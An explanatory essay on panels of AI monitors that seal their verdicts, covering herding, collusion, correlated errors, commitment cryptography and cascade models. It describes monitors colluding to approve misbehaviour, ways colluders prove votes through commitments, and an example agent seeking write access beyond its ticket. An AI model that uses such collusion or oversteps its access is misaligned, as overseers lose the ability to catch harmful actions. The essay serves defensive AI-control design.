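# Sealed simultaneous verdicts from several AI monitors

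## What sealed verdicts are and what they are meant to prevent

Companies now let AI agents do things that used to need a person, such as paying an invoice, changing code or altering a server's settings. Some of these actions turn out to be harmful, so developers commonly use a monitor, a second AI model that reads a proposed action and judges whether it is acceptable before it is carried out. A single monitor can overlook something, so a developer may use several. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), a paper on testing agents safely, describes such a panel. Each monitor receives the requested action together with the agent's task, permissions and history, and the system then allows the action, blocks it or pauses it for a human.

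Under sealed verdicts, each monitor on the panel commits to its judgement before it can see any other judgement on the same case. All the judgements then become readable at the same moment, called the reveal. Supporters claim that this stops monitors from following each other and from colluding. The claim about following is nearly true by construction, but the claim about collusion needs much more support.

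### Three ways to judge one request

Suppose an AI agent runs a company's IT support desk. It receives a ticket to give a reporting tool read access to one table of the customer database. The agent instead requests write access to the whole database for an account it created that morning, saying this will save time on later tickets. A simple rule flags any request that widens access and holds it for monitors A, B and C to judge. Each monitor answers "safe" or "unsafe" and states its confidence. Judging alone, A would miss the new account and answer "safe" with 90% confidence. B and C would notice the account and answer "unsafe", B with 60% confidence and C with 70%.

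If the company runs the monitors in sequence, B's prompt contains A's verdict. B has noticed the odd account, but A is 90% confident and B only 60%, so B may well conclude that the account has an innocent explanation. If so, C then reads two "safe" verdicts and does the same. The log shows a unanimous panel, and the access is approved because of A's careless reading.

In an open discussion, the monitors write in a shared thread before they vote. This could help, because B might mention the account and A might look again. It could also fail if B says nothing after A's confident opening. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) finds more generally that whether discussion beats a majority vote over independent answers depends on whether members voice their dissent.

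With sealed verdicts, A records "safe" while B and C record "unsafe", and the request fails by two to one. Anyone reviewing the case also learns that the panel split, which the sequential version would have hidden. The example favours sealing because the majority happens to read the file correctly. If two of the three had missed the account, sealing would have preserved an error that discussion might have corrected.

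### The procedure step by step

A sealed round on the database request runs as follows.

1. The orchestrator, the ordinary software that runs the panel, holds the action and sends A, B and C the same case file. It contains the exact request, the ticket, the agent's permissions, its recent actions and its stated reason.
2. Each monitor works in a separate context, meaning a fresh session that holds only the instructions and the case file. The monitors share no memory and no message channel.
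3. Each monitor records a verdict and a confidence figure. From that point it cannot change them, and the other monitors cannot read them.
4. The round closes at a deadline. The company must decide beforehand what a missing verdict means. For access to customer data, counting silence as "unsafe" is the cautious choice.
5. The orchestrator opens all the verdicts together.
6. A counting rule, which the company also chose beforehand, turns the verdicts into a decision. Two "safe" verdicts out of three might be enough, or the company might demand all three.

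There are two ways to keep the verdicts hidden in step 3, and *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for AI agents that review entries in a shared knowledge base, allows either. Reviewers can submit a cryptographic commitment, which fixes a vote without disclosing it, or the orchestrator can withhold the votes until the deadline. Withholding is enough in a company that trusts its own orchestrator, and sealing then requires little more than running the monitors in parallel and not sharing their outputs with one another. Cryptography matters when somebody does not trust the operator, or wants to check later that no verdict changed after the others became known.

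*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the more detailed versions for AI auditing. Its auditors, who include both language models and people, vote pass or fail on individual steps of an AI system's reasoning. They commit their votes in one time window and open them in a later one. An auditor who commits a vote but fails to open it loses its deposit for that round. A step passes only with two thirds of the weighted vote. *TRUST* puts a typical session without human experts at about 7.5 seconds, compared with 5.2 seconds for a single central model, and a database request can wait that long. Human experts add between one and five minutes.

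### How monitors come to agree and be wrong

A panel of monitors can be more accurate than a single monitor. If monitors A, B and C each err on one case in five, and their errors are independent, the majority errs with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, or about one case in ten. If B and C just repeat A's verdict, the panel errs on one case in five, as A would alone, but its unanimity makes the result look more reliable. Herding, collusion and correlated errors can all remove the benefit of a panel, and sealing acts directly only on herding.

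Herding means that judges follow earlier judges instead of their own reading of the evidence. Monitor A's verdict is some evidence about the request, so monitor B may be right to give it weight. But if B simply follows A, monitor C makes a mistake by counting B's verdict as a second piece of evidence. Judges can also follow others for social reasons. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) told six language models what other participants preferred, then asked them to vote on which fruit to display in a room, a question with no right answer. Four of the six went along with the others more often when their ballots were named than when they were anonymous. The others' opinions were the same in both versions, so better information cannot explain the difference.

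A related fault, anchoring, is the pull of a judgement towards a value the judge has just seen, even a meaningless one. In a classic experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people estimated the share of African countries in the United Nations at 25% after a wheel of fortune stopped at 10, and at 45% after it stopped at 65. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in AI judges. Seven of eight models marked a text lower on average when told that it was a revision and had earlier received a low score, although that score had been drawn at random. The paper describes leaving such information out as the direct safeguard. Sealing does this with the other monitors' verdicts, but it does not remove numbers from the case file itself. If the rule that flagged the database request also produced a risk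 score, and the orchestrator passed that score along, all three monitors would see the same anchor.

Colluding monitors, by contrast, have stopped trying to answer the question they were asked and act instead on a shared aim or rule. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) distinguishes explicit collusion, which uses meetings or messages, from tacit collusion, in which the parties observe and match each other's moves without communicating. For example, A and C might both be disposed to approve anything that gives AI agents more access, and neither would need to message the other. Such a disposition can arise without a plot. *PROVE* (2026), a study of AI agents that review each other's work, traces collusion to feedback that rewarded agents for accepting work without the required evidence.

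Sealing closes the message channel between monitors during the round. It also prevents a monitor from checking, before it votes, whether a partner has kept its side of a bargain, as long as the partner cannot prove its vote early. Sealing does not affect a rule that the monitors already share when the case file arrives. The essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* holds that collusion among question-answering AI systems "can readily be avoided", but its argument concerns the conditions that would make collusion a losing strategy, and hiding verdicts for a few seconds is at best one such condition.

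Correlated errors are mistakes that several monitors make on the same cases even when none has seen another's verdict. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) gives an example in which three strong models check a payment against the same invoice e-mail, which an attacker has forged, and all three approve the payment. In the database case, a forged ticket for write access would have the same effect. The reveal would show three sealed "safe" verdicts, which would look more convincing than three open ones.

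Zanolini's measurements also raise a difficulty for the first step of the procedure. In his payment tests, every reliable way of fooling a monitor into approving a fraud came through one source of evidence and reached only the monitors that read that source. He therefore recommends giving monitors different records to check, and counting sources instead of votes. Sending every monitor the same file makes their verdicts easy to compare, but a deception in that file can then reach all of them.

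Monitors can share errors without any attacker. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, had six models judge whether pieces of content were harmful, without seeing one another's answers. If their errors had been unrelated, a majority vote would have raised false alarms on 8.6% of the harmless items. It raised them on 21.6%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a starker case, in which nine judges provided the equivalent of about two independent votes. That paper calls shared errors "herding", a word that elsewhere means copying. The distinction matters because hiding verdicts prevents copying but does not remove shared errors.

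### When the monitor may not be honest

Some panels include an untrusted monitor, one that the operator cannot assume is honest. The term comes from AI control, a line of research on getting useful work out of models that may have aims of their own. An operator could avoid untrusted monitors by using only older, weaker models, but these may be unable to evaluate what a capable agent does. The obvious alternative is a second copy of the agent's own model, which is as capable as the agent.

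That copy may be a poor judge of the agent, most obviously because it may share the agent's aims. In *Model Organisms of Collusion*, Rivera, Spiesberger and colleagues (2026) define a monitor's collusion as recognising a misbehaviour and reporting it as acceptable, and they note that this requires no signal from the agent. They trained two large open models to misbehave in certain ways and to cover for the same misbehaviour when reviewing it. Across four kinds of misbehaviour, the trained monitors approved about 91% of the bad items, while the original models had missed between 18% and 25%. Because the models were trained to collude, the result shows how such a monitor would behave but is little evidence of how often one arises without that training.

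An honest copy can also misjudge the agent's actions. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models and found that they often rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared in the conversation as something they had just done. In one setting, this made a monitor five times more likely to approve a code patch that had followed malicious instructions planted in the files. Simply telling the monitor that the same model wrote the action did not produce the effect, and judging the action in a new conversation largely avoided it. A separate context is therefore useful even with a single monitor, but it does not help in the same way if the copy shares the agent's aims or misreads the log as the agent did.

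### Where the idea comes from, and how far anyone has tested it

Sealed verdicts resemble two older practices, sealed bidding and independent peer review. Idowu and colleagues explain that in sealed bidding, each firm submits one secret offer, so a member of a price-fixing cartel can undercut the agreed price without immediate detection. In independent peer review, each referee of a scientific paper writes a report before reading the others, so the journal gets several separate judgments instead of one that the other referees repeat. The bidding analogy is weaker, because a bidder who breaks the cartel's agreement wins a contract, while a monitor that stops colluding gains nothing unless the designer rewards it.

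Sealed submission is now common in designs for AI systems. *Foresight Arena* (2026) uses it to stop competing AI agents from copying each other's forecasts, and *InfiCoEvalChain* (2026) uses it to stop evaluators from copying each other's scores for language models. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) uses the same cryptography differently, to lock in an AI judge's score before the judge learns which model wrote the answer. Its experiment measures how the model's name affects the score, so it doesn't show whether judges follow each other.

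There appears to be no published experiment that directly tests this design by having several AI monitors judge flagged agent actions, once with sealed verdicts and once with open ones, and comparing how often each panel is right. The nearest comparison is in *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), where four models proposed answers to graduate-level science questions and then voted on them. The answer that received the first vote won in 54.1% of the tasks when the models could not see the running tally, and in 67.8% when they could. This is good evidence that visible votes attract further votes, but it leaves open whether hiding the tally produced better answers. The models could also read each other's proposed answers in both versions.

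Hu and Qu's study is closer to monitoring, since its models judged whether content was safe. After all six models had read a message in which six invented peers called a harmless item unsafe, the panel's false alarm rate rose from 21.6% to 100%. The models gave in to about 75% of pushes towards "unsafe" and 17% of pushes towards "safe". A visible wrong verdict on the database request might therefore be more likely to block a harmless change than to let a dangerous one through. But the researchers wrote the peers' verdicts themselves rather than taking them from real models. Hu and Qu note that separate contexts would block this influence, and add that such designs "should be evaluated directly".

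The case for sealing therefore has to draw on evidence from other settings. Formal models can show when hiding a verdict improves a panel and when it throws away useful information, but only for judges who behave as the model assumes. Experiments on language models measure how strongly a visible verdict moves an AI judge, but mostly on quiz questions, essay scores and content moderation, where there is no log to search and no agent is hiding anything. Trials with people come closer to the missing comparison because they test blind second opinions against open ones, but a tired human reader and a language model may err in different ways. The records of cartels, sports judges and network validators cover years of behaviour by participants with money or reputations at stake, some of whom wanted to cheat, but it is seldom possible to separate the effect of secrecy cleanly from other influences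 in these records.

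## Commitment protocols: how a verdict is locked and opened

A sealed round needs a way to hold each verdict from when a monitor records it until the reveal. Cryptographers use a commitment for this. A sound commitment is hiding, meaning nobody else can work out the value before its owner opens it, and binding, meaning the owner cannot later open it to a different value. In the database case, hiding keeps A's confident "safe" from B and C, and binding stops A from switching to "unsafe" after seeing that the other two disagree.

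### Hashing a verdict with a salt

Most systems build commitments from a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a string of fixed length. The same text always produces the same string. No one can feasibly recover the text from the string except by guessing, or find two texts that produce the same string.

Suppose A hashes the single word "safe" and posts the result where B and C can read it. A is bound to its verdict because it cannot make the word "unsafe" produce the same string. But the string doesn't hide the verdict, because B can hash both words and see which one matches. If A adds its confidence as a whole percentage, B has 202 combinations to try, which takes a computer a fraction of a second.

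The remedy is a salt, a long random number that A draws for this one case and keeps secret until the reveal. A hashes the verdict and the salt together, so B would have to guess the salt as well. The agents in *Foresight Arena* use 32-byte salts, which have about 10⁷⁷ possible values. At the reveal, A discloses its verdict and salt, and anybody can hash them again and compare the result with the string A posted earlier. To cheat, A would need another salt that gives the same string with the opposite verdict, and a good hash function makes such a salt practically impossible to find.

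A monitor that loses its salt cannot open its verdict. Kleros, an online court that pays jurors to settle disputes, makes lost salts recoverable. According to Lesaege, George and Ast (2021) in *Kleros Long Paper v2.0.2*, the court's software makes the salt by using the juror's private key to sign a text that identifies the dispute. The juror can recover the salt by signing the same text again, while nobody without the key can produce it. A monitor that crashes halfway through a round could recover its salt in the same way.

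### What belongs inside the commitment

A salt does not stop one monitor from copying another's commitment without knowing the verdict inside it. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2020) found this fault when it audited UMA, a system whose token holders vote on the prices that financial contracts depend on. UMA's voters hashed a price with a salt, and nothing in the hash identified the voter. Anyone could post a copy of a large holder's hash, wait for that holder to reveal the price and salt, and then reveal the same pair. On a panel of monitors, monitor C could copy monitor A's vote in the same way without reading the case file.

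OpenZeppelin recommended hashing the voter's address along with the price, and as good practice the time, the item and the voting round. The contract documentation from UMA now lists all of these. For a panel of monitors the equivalent would be

H(case number, monitor identity, verdict, confidence, salt)

where H is the hash function. If C copies A's string, the check fails at the reveal, because the orchestrator hashes C's disclosure with C's identity in it. The case number gives the same protection against a commitment that somebody reuses from an earlier case. Designs for AI systems do not always include both. The formula in *Foresight Arena* contains the round but not the agent's identity, and the one that Huang and colleagues give for AI auditors contains only the vote and the salt. As written, both allow blind copying unless another part of the software rejects duplicate strings.

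A designer might want to lock the evidence too. Each monitor would first write down what it found, the system would freeze that record, and the monitor would then decide from the record alone. An auditor could later check that the verdict followed from the evidence. *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (Divyansh Singh, 2026) tested this kind of procedure on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Each model judged which of two answers was better in 1,500 comparisons with known human preferences. Singh ran every comparison under four procedures and with the answers in both orders, which gave 24,000 judgements.

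Asking for evidence barely changed agreement with the human choice when the judge could still see the answers. Claude agreed in 76.0% of cases, against 75.3% under ordinary judging, and GPT-5 in 75.6%, against 75.8%. But when one call wrote the evidence and a second call saw only that frozen record, not the answers, agreement fell to 71.7% for Claude and 70.0% for GPT-5. Swapping the order of the answers then changed Claude's verdict in 18.9% of comparisons, up from 10.9% under ordinary judging, and GPT-5's in 15.9%, up from 8.3%. Claude also wrote about three times as much text per judgement with the frozen record.

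Singh's procedure added a second call, froze the record and removed the answers at the same time, so the experiment can't show which change made the results worse. Most likely, the record left out something the second call needed. The experiment also measured agreement with human preferences, which is quite different from judging whether an agent's action was harmful. Still, the typical pair of answers was 1,000 to 3,100 characters long, and an agent's log can be far longer, so a summary of it can leave out more. It seems better to let each monitor read the whole case file until it commits, and then to lock its notes together with its verdict.

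### When a monitor does not open its verdict

Monitors rarely open their verdicts at the same instant. Say the database request needs two "safe" verdicts. B has opened "safe", C has opened "unsafe", and A, which committed "safe", goes last. If A opens, the request passes. If A stays silent and silence counts as "unsafe", the request fails. In effect, A votes again, now knowing how the other two voted. The herding that the seal should prevent can therefore return at the reveal.

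That default is still cautious, since a silent monitor can block an action but cannot get one approved. Ignoring missing verdicts and approving ties would be worse, because a monitor that had committed "unsafe" could let the request through by not opening its verdict.

Most systems set deadlines and penalise participants who miss them. UMA allows 24 hours for committing and another 24 for opening, and according to its *Voting* guide, participants lose part of their stake for every vote they do not cast. Kleros penalises a juror who forgets to open her vote as if she had never voted. A lost deposit may matter to an organisation that runs a monitor, but hardly to the model itself. If one company runs all the monitors, the simplest equivalent is to log an error whenever a monitor fails to open its verdict. Otherwise a monitor could hide its mistakes by leaving its verdict sealed whenever the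 others disagreed with it.

The weight of each vote also has to be fixed before the first vote is opened. UMA weights votes by token holdings, and OpenZeppelin found that the system recorded those holdings only when the first voter opened their vote. Anyone who anticipated that opening could buy or sell tokens beforehand and change the weight of a vote already cast. A panel that gives more weight to monitors with a better track record should freeze the weights while all the verdicts are still sealed.

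Timed decryption goes further by opening the verdict without the monitor's involvement. In threshold encryption, the monitor encrypts its verdict with a public key that belongs to a group of n key-holders, and any t of them can decrypt it together once the deadline passes. *Shielded Voting Using Threshold Encryption* (Bezzenberger and Luhn, 2022) presents Shutter, a tool that does this for votes in online organisations. According to *Shielded Voting by Shutter on GitCoin*, Shutter has handled 216,805 votes on more than 2,330 proposals, and Bittensor, a network that pays for machine-learning work, uses timed encryption for its validators' scores.

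Threshold encryption moves the trust to the key-holders. With five key-holders and a threshold of three, any three can collude to read the verdicts early, and any three can block the reveal by refusing to take part. If the threshold is raised to four, reading early takes four colluders, but two refusals are enough to block the reveal.

### Proving a verdict before the reveal

This section has so far assumed that monitors want to keep their verdicts secret, but colluding monitors may want to reveal them. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued in a 2015 post for the Ethereum Foundation that ordinary commitments help colluders.

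Buterin had in mind systems that pay people for voting with the majority on a question of fact. Paul Sztorc designed one with a clever defence against collusion. The majority takes money from the minority, and takes more when the votes are more divided. Anyone who receives a message proposing that everybody vote for a false answer therefore has to wonder whether the sender plans to vote for the true one and collect. That suspicion makes collusion hard to organise. But with a hash commitment, the sender can commit to the false answer first and then privately share the vote and the salt. The recipient hashes them, finds the same string on the public record and knows that the sender can't switch to the true answer.

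Binding makes this proof convincing. If a trusted collector withholds the verdicts instead, A can tell C that it voted "safe", but C cannot verify this. A cryptographic seal can thus give colluding monitors a way to prove their votes to each other that they would otherwise lack. According to Buterin, letting voters replace their commitments until the deadline does not solve the problem, because a colluder can lock up money that it forfeits if it changes its vote.

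Jurors in Kleros are strangers with money at stake, and Lesaege and colleagues list three ways a juror can open her commitment early. She can publish the salt, give a zero-knowledge proof that reveals her committed vote and nothing else, or sign a contract with herself that destroys a deposit if she votes differently. An automatic penalty for leaked salts would catch only the first. Kleros therefore planned to let anyone accuse a juror of early opening before a separate panel of jurors and receive part of her stake if she was found guilty. In *Learning and Improvement in Kleros Mechanism Design*, George calls the contest cat-and-mouse but still thinks commitments are worthwhile, because most jurors are not malicious and will keep their votes to themselves.

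AI monitors are easier to restrain than jurors in one respect, because a language model does not have to handle its own commitment. Ordinary software around the model can draw the salt, compute the hash and hold both until the reveal. A model that never sees its salt cannot disclose it or use it in a zero-knowledge proof, and a model without a message channel cannot send a proof to anyone. The danger then comes mainly from whoever controls that software. For example, if three companies each supply a monitor, two of them could still exchange salts.

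### Betting against voters who leak

Buterin's own proposal was to make leaks expensive. Between the commitment and the reveal, anyone may place an anonymous bet on how a particular voter has voted, and the voter has to accept it. Let P be the share of all voters who turn out to have chosen X, and let N be the size of the bet. If the target chose X, the target pays the bettor N × (1 − P). If not, the bettor pays the target N × P. A bettor who believes that the target chose X with probability q can therefore expect to gain

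q × N × (1 − P) − (1 − q) × N × P = N × (q − P).

A bettor who knows only the general trend has q = P and gains nothing on average. Suppose that 30% of a large panel votes "safe" and monitor A proves to a partner that it did. The partner can then bet on A with q = 1 and gain 0.7N. A cannot tell whether the bet came from the partner or from someone guessing, so it risks betrayal whenever it leaks its vote.

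Under the formula, if the whole panel agrees to vote "safe" and does so, P is 1 and the bets pay nothing, so the deterrent depends on somebody breaking the agreement. On a panel of three, C could vote "unsafe" and bet on its two partners, earning N/3 from each.

Buterin saw two weaknesses. Malicious bettors could force others to gamble and then blackmail them, although he suggested limiting this by capping the size of bets. Voters with known habits would also lose money without having leaked anything. His example was a vote on a price, where an outsider who knows which exchange each voter consults can guess the votes from the exchanges' published prices. The second weakness is serious for AI monitors, because anyone able to run the same model on the same case file could often predict its verdict, and would win money from the monitor whenever that verdict differed from the trend.

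Kleros has studied such games but has been slow to adopt them. In the forum thread *Research on anti-pre-revelation games*, a reader asked how anyone would know whom to bet against. The reply was that nobody should know unless a juror had leaked, which is the purpose of the game. It also described the idea as research that would not be in the next release, and the 2021 paper still lists it as research.

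### Voting without receipts

It would be better if voters could not prove how they voted. In Jon's forum thread *Cryptoeconomics in Kleros*, one participant cited Austin Williams, a theorist at the prediction market Augur, for the view that commitments are useful only when their owner wants to keep the secret, and that nobody can stop an owner from sharing it. Buterin answered that this is not true in general. Some voting schemes leave the voter without convincing proof, though they rely on a group of servers, enough of which must be trustworthy.

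Such schemes are called receipt-free, and they go back to *Receipt-Free Secret-Ballot Elections* (Tuinstra and Benaloh, 1994). Earlier electronic voting systems let everyone verify the count, but they also left each voter with a receipt, meaning data that could prove how she had voted. A vote buyer could demand that proof before paying. In a paper election the voting booth prevents this, because a voter can promise one vote and cast another. The 1994 paper presented protocols meant to give electronic voters the same freedom. *Efficient Receipt-Free Voting Based on Homomorphic Encryption* (Hirt and Sako, 2000) showed that one of those protocols, which divides the work among several authorities, did leave a receipt. The replacement it proposed needs a secret channel from the authorities to each voter.

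A more recent design, *Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure*, shows how to make a receipt unreliable as evidence of a vote. Voters sign their votes with a personal key, encrypt them for an operator and post them in public. A voter can also send an encrypted message that replaces her key, after which the operator ignores anything signed with the old one. She can still prove that a posted message contains a vote for X, but not that the vote counted, because she might have replaced her key beforehand. The operator then publishes the result with a zero-knowledge proof that it processed every message correctly. A dishonest operator could help colluders by disclosing votes, but it could not falsify the count.

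The design has known weaknesses. A commenter pointed out that whoever posts the first message can prove that no key change came before it. The suggested fix was for every voter's software to change keys at the start. A voter can also sell a key locked inside tamper-proof hardware, and the design only partly addresses this.

Receipt-freeness would protect a panel of monitors only until the reveal. Once the system publishes each verdict under its monitor's name, colluding monitors can check each other's verdicts without any special proof. But an auditor needs the named verdicts to find out which monitor keeps making mistakes. One compromise is to give the named verdicts to the auditor and only the panel's decision to the monitors and their suppliers.

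### When one trusted collector is enough

The choice between these methods depends mainly on whom the participants distrust.

| Method | Who could read a verdict early | Can a monitor refuse to open? | Can a monitor prove its verdict early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted collector | The collector | No | Not without the collector's help |
| Hash and salt | Only the holder of the salt | Yes | Yes |
| Threshold encryption | Enough key-holders acting together | No | Yes, by disclosing the random numbers used to encrypt |
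| Receipt-free voting with an operator | The operator | No | Not convincingly |

If one company runs all three monitors, its orchestrator can act as the collector, just as the court in George's example could keep a private list of the votes if it had a trusted operator. Cryptography becomes worthwhile when, for example, a bank, its software supplier and an insurer each run one monitor and none of them wants another's server to hold its verdict in readable form.

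A single collector can also make a later audit possible by salting and hashing each verdict itself and sending the hashes to an outside party before the reveal. The monitors never receive the salts, so they cannot use the hashes to prove to each other what verdicts they gave. The collector could still read the verdicts early, but it could not change them after sending the hashes without the outside party noticing.

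Pardasani and Singh designed their ledger for AI judges to be auditable, because an operator who claims to have run a blind test usually can't prove it. A judge posts a salted hash of its score before the answer's author discloses its identity, then reveals the score so the ledger can check it against the hash.

In an experiment meant to show that names matter, seven models scored answers to 58 questions, half of them factual and half on politics or matters of preference. Three of the models had also written the answers, though none scored its own. Each judge scored the answers once without the author's name and once with it. Adding the name changed some scores substantially. On questions about the rivalry over computer chips, it raised the score GLM 5.1 gave Sarvam M, an Indian model, by 7 points and the score Qwen3 32B gave it by 5.2 points. On factual questions the differences were mostly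 negligible.

The evidence for these shifts is thin. One of the clearest results, Llama 3.3 70B's preference for a named GPT OSS 120B on political questions, is based on nine questions. The two main results tables compare 36 pairs of judge and author. Only three pass the usual 5% significance test, about one more than chance alone would produce, and none would survive a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The direction of the shifts is also not entirely clear, because the paper's formula subtracts the named score from the anonymous one, but Pardasani and Singh interpret a positive result as a gain from being named. They call the study a pilot and ask for larger samples.

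They also collected the scores by hand through a web page, so the experiment did not test the ledger. The ledger can show that a judge fixed its score before the author's name appeared there, but not that the judge hadn't learned the name elsewhere. Pardasani and Singh accept that a judge might recognise an author by its style. The system also does not seal the judges' scores from one another because, as they describe it, a judge opens its score as soon as the author is named, without waiting for the other judges to commit. A panel of monitors could use the same system, but the ledger would have to reject every opening until all the monitors had committed.

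## Herding models: when hiding earlier verdicts helps

Sealing verdicts is worth the trouble only if monitors judge better without seeing one another's answers. Economists have studied this question for investors, voters and jurors since the early 1990s. Some of their models strongly support hiding earlier verdicts. In others, hiding them makes no difference or deprives the panel of information it needed.

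### How a cascade starts

The case for hiding earlier verdicts begins with Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). Both papers show that sensible people who decide in turn can end up ignoring their own evidence. An informational cascade begins when a judge does best to follow the earlier judges, whatever its own evidence suggests.

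Suppose a flagged action is equally likely to be safe or harmful. Each monitor reads the case and forms an impression that is right 70% of the time, and the monitors' mistakes are independent. They answer in turn, and each sees the earlier verdicts but not the reasons for them. Each aims only to get its own verdict right.

Monitor A follows its impression and answers "safe". If B's impression is also "safe", B agrees. If B's impression is "unsafe", the two impressions cancel out and each answer is 50% likely. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch assume that a judge in this position tosses a coin.

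Monitor C now sees two "safe" verdicts, but its own impression is "unsafe". To apply Bayes' rule, C compares how likely those verdicts and its own impression would be if the correct answer were "safe" with how likely they would be if it were "unsafe".

- If the action is safe, A reads it correctly with probability 0.7. B answers "safe" if it reads correctly, or if it misreads and the coin lands on "safe", which gives 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. C misreads with probability 0.3. The product is 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.3 = 0.1785.
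- If the action is harmful, A misreads with probability 0.3. B answers "safe" with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, and C reads correctly with probability 0.7. The product is 0.3 × 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.1365.

The probability that the action is safe is therefore 0.1785 / (0.1785 + 0.1365), or about 57%, so C should answer "safe" against its own impression. C would have given the same answer with the opposite impression, so monitor D learns nothing from its verdict. D faces the same choice as C and also follows, as does every later monitor.

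The same figures show how often the panel ends up right. The first two verdicts are both correct with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. Otherwise they split and cancel, and the next two monitors start afresh. The cascade that eventually forms is correct with probability

0.595 / (0.595 + 0.195) = 0.753.

Adding monitors cannot raise this figure, because the later ones only repeat the verdict.

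The coin noticeably affects the cascade's accuracy. If B instead always follows its own impression when torn, two matching verdicts mean two matching impressions. Both are right with probability 0.7² = 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.3² = 0.09, so the cascade is correct with probability 0.49 / 0.58, or about 84%.

### What independent votes add

With sealed verdicts, each monitor has to vote on its own impression. The Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem applies to votes like this if the voters err independently. If each voter is right more than half the time, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the group grows, and approaches certainty. If each is right less than half the time, a larger group does worse.

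A majority of nine is correct when five, six, seven, eight or nine monitors are. At 70% accuracy each, those probabilities add up to

0.1715 + 0.2668 + 0.2668 + 0.1556 + 0.0404 = 0.901.

The table gives the chance of a correct majority for several panel sizes.

| Monitors | Visible verdicts, coin toss when torn | Visible verdicts, own impression when torn | Sealed verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74.2% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
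| 5 | 75.1% | 81.9% | 83.7% |
| 9 | 75.3% | 84.0% | 90.1% |
| Very many | 75.3% | 84.5% | Close to 100% |

On a panel of three, sealing verdicts improves accuracy by about four percentage points if the monitors would otherwise toss a coin when the evidence is evenly balanced. It gives no improvement if they would follow their own impression instead, because two matching verdicts already decide the vote, whether or not the third monitor copies them. The cascade argument is therefore much stronger for large panels than for the small ones a company is likely to run.

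The last column also depends heavily on the monitors' errors being independent, so correlated errors would lower its figures. The other columns assume that monitors weigh earlier verdicts exactly as Bayes' rule requires. A language model that gives a visible verdict too much weight would herd sooner than predicted, and one that gives it too little would herd later.

### Order, delay and confidence figures

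If a company does show earlier verdicts, the order of the monitors matters. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that when the most accurate judge goes first, everyone else follows it. Suppose monitor A goes first and is right 75% of the time, while the others are right 70% of the time. The others should then defer to A even when their own impressions differ, so the panel is only as accurate as A. Putting the weakest monitor first would preserve more information, because a better-informed later monitor can break a cascade.

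Bikhchandani and colleagues also observe that hiding the first few decisions and showing them only to those who come later may work better than showing every decision from the start. For example, eight monitors could seal their verdicts, and a ninth could read them all before deciding. With the figures above, the ninth would be right 90.1% of the time, exactly as often as a sealed majority of nine.

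A cascade is also easy to break from outside, since it rests on the evidence of only a few early judges. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the probability that a group ends up in the correct cascade over 1,000 decisions when each judge is right 75% of the time. It is 0.81 without new public information, 0.86 with an average of one piece of public evidence per 1,000 decisions, and 0.98 with an average of ten. A panel of nine is too small to rely on such evidence arriving by chance, but its orchestrator could deliberately add a fresh log entry or a human's note.

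Most of the loss comes from reducing each judgement to one word. When B answers "safe", C can't tell whether B's evidence agreed with A's, or conflicted with it and B tossed a coin. Suppose instead that each monitor reports its probability that the action is safe, after taking the earlier reports into account. A reports 70%. If B's impression is "unsafe", B reports 50%, and C can work out what B's impression was. The ninth report then reflects all nine impressions, and a decision based on it is right 90.1% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a similar result by the economist In Ho Lee, that behaviour generally converges on the correct choice when people can choose from a continuous range of actions.

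This works only if the figures mean what they say. In the database case, A was 90% confident in "safe", B 60% confident in "unsafe" and C 70% confident in "unsafe". If these are independent judgements, the odds that the request is safe are

(9/1) × (4/6) × (3/7) = 2.57,

which is a probability of 72%. Pooling the figures would approve the request that a simple majority blocked, because A's careless reading came with the most confidence. Sealing the figures would not help, since the mistake lies in how the orchestrator combines them. A company should check how often each monitor is right at each level of confidence before it gives the figures any weight.

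### Voters who care about the panel's decision

In the cascade models, each judge gains or loses by its own answer. A member of a panel may care instead about what the panel decides, which changes the reasoning. Dekel and Piccione (2000), in *Sequential Voting Procedures in Symmetric Binary Elections*, studied equilibria among such voters, meaning patterns of voting in which nobody can do better by changing only their own vote.

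They start by observing that a vote matters only when it is pivotal, meaning that it changes the outcome. Suppose monitors A, B and C decide by majority, each voting on its own impression. C's sealed vote matters only if A and B disagree. C can therefore reason as though they had disagreed, in which case their evidence cancels out and C should follow its own.

If C sees A's and B's verdicts and they disagree, C learns only what it had already assumed. If they agree, the decision is made and C gains nothing by copying them. B can reason in the same way after seeing A's verdict, because B's vote matters only if C votes differently from A. Dekel and Piccione prove more generally that if all voters use the same rule, and that rule makes some use of their evidence, an equilibrium of simultaneous voting is also an equilibrium when they vote in any order. Later voters know more, but the extra knowledge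 does not help them when their vote can change the decision.

For such voters, hiding earlier verdicts is unnecessary, though it may still be a useful precaution. Dekel and Piccione mention work by Mark Fey and Jörgen Wit, who found a second equilibrium in a special case of sequential voting. In that equilibrium, people vote on their own evidence until one option leads by two votes, and then everybody backs the leader. Sealing prevents this because nobody can see the lead. Dekel and Piccione doubt that it matters much in practice, because simultaneous voting has bad equilibria too.

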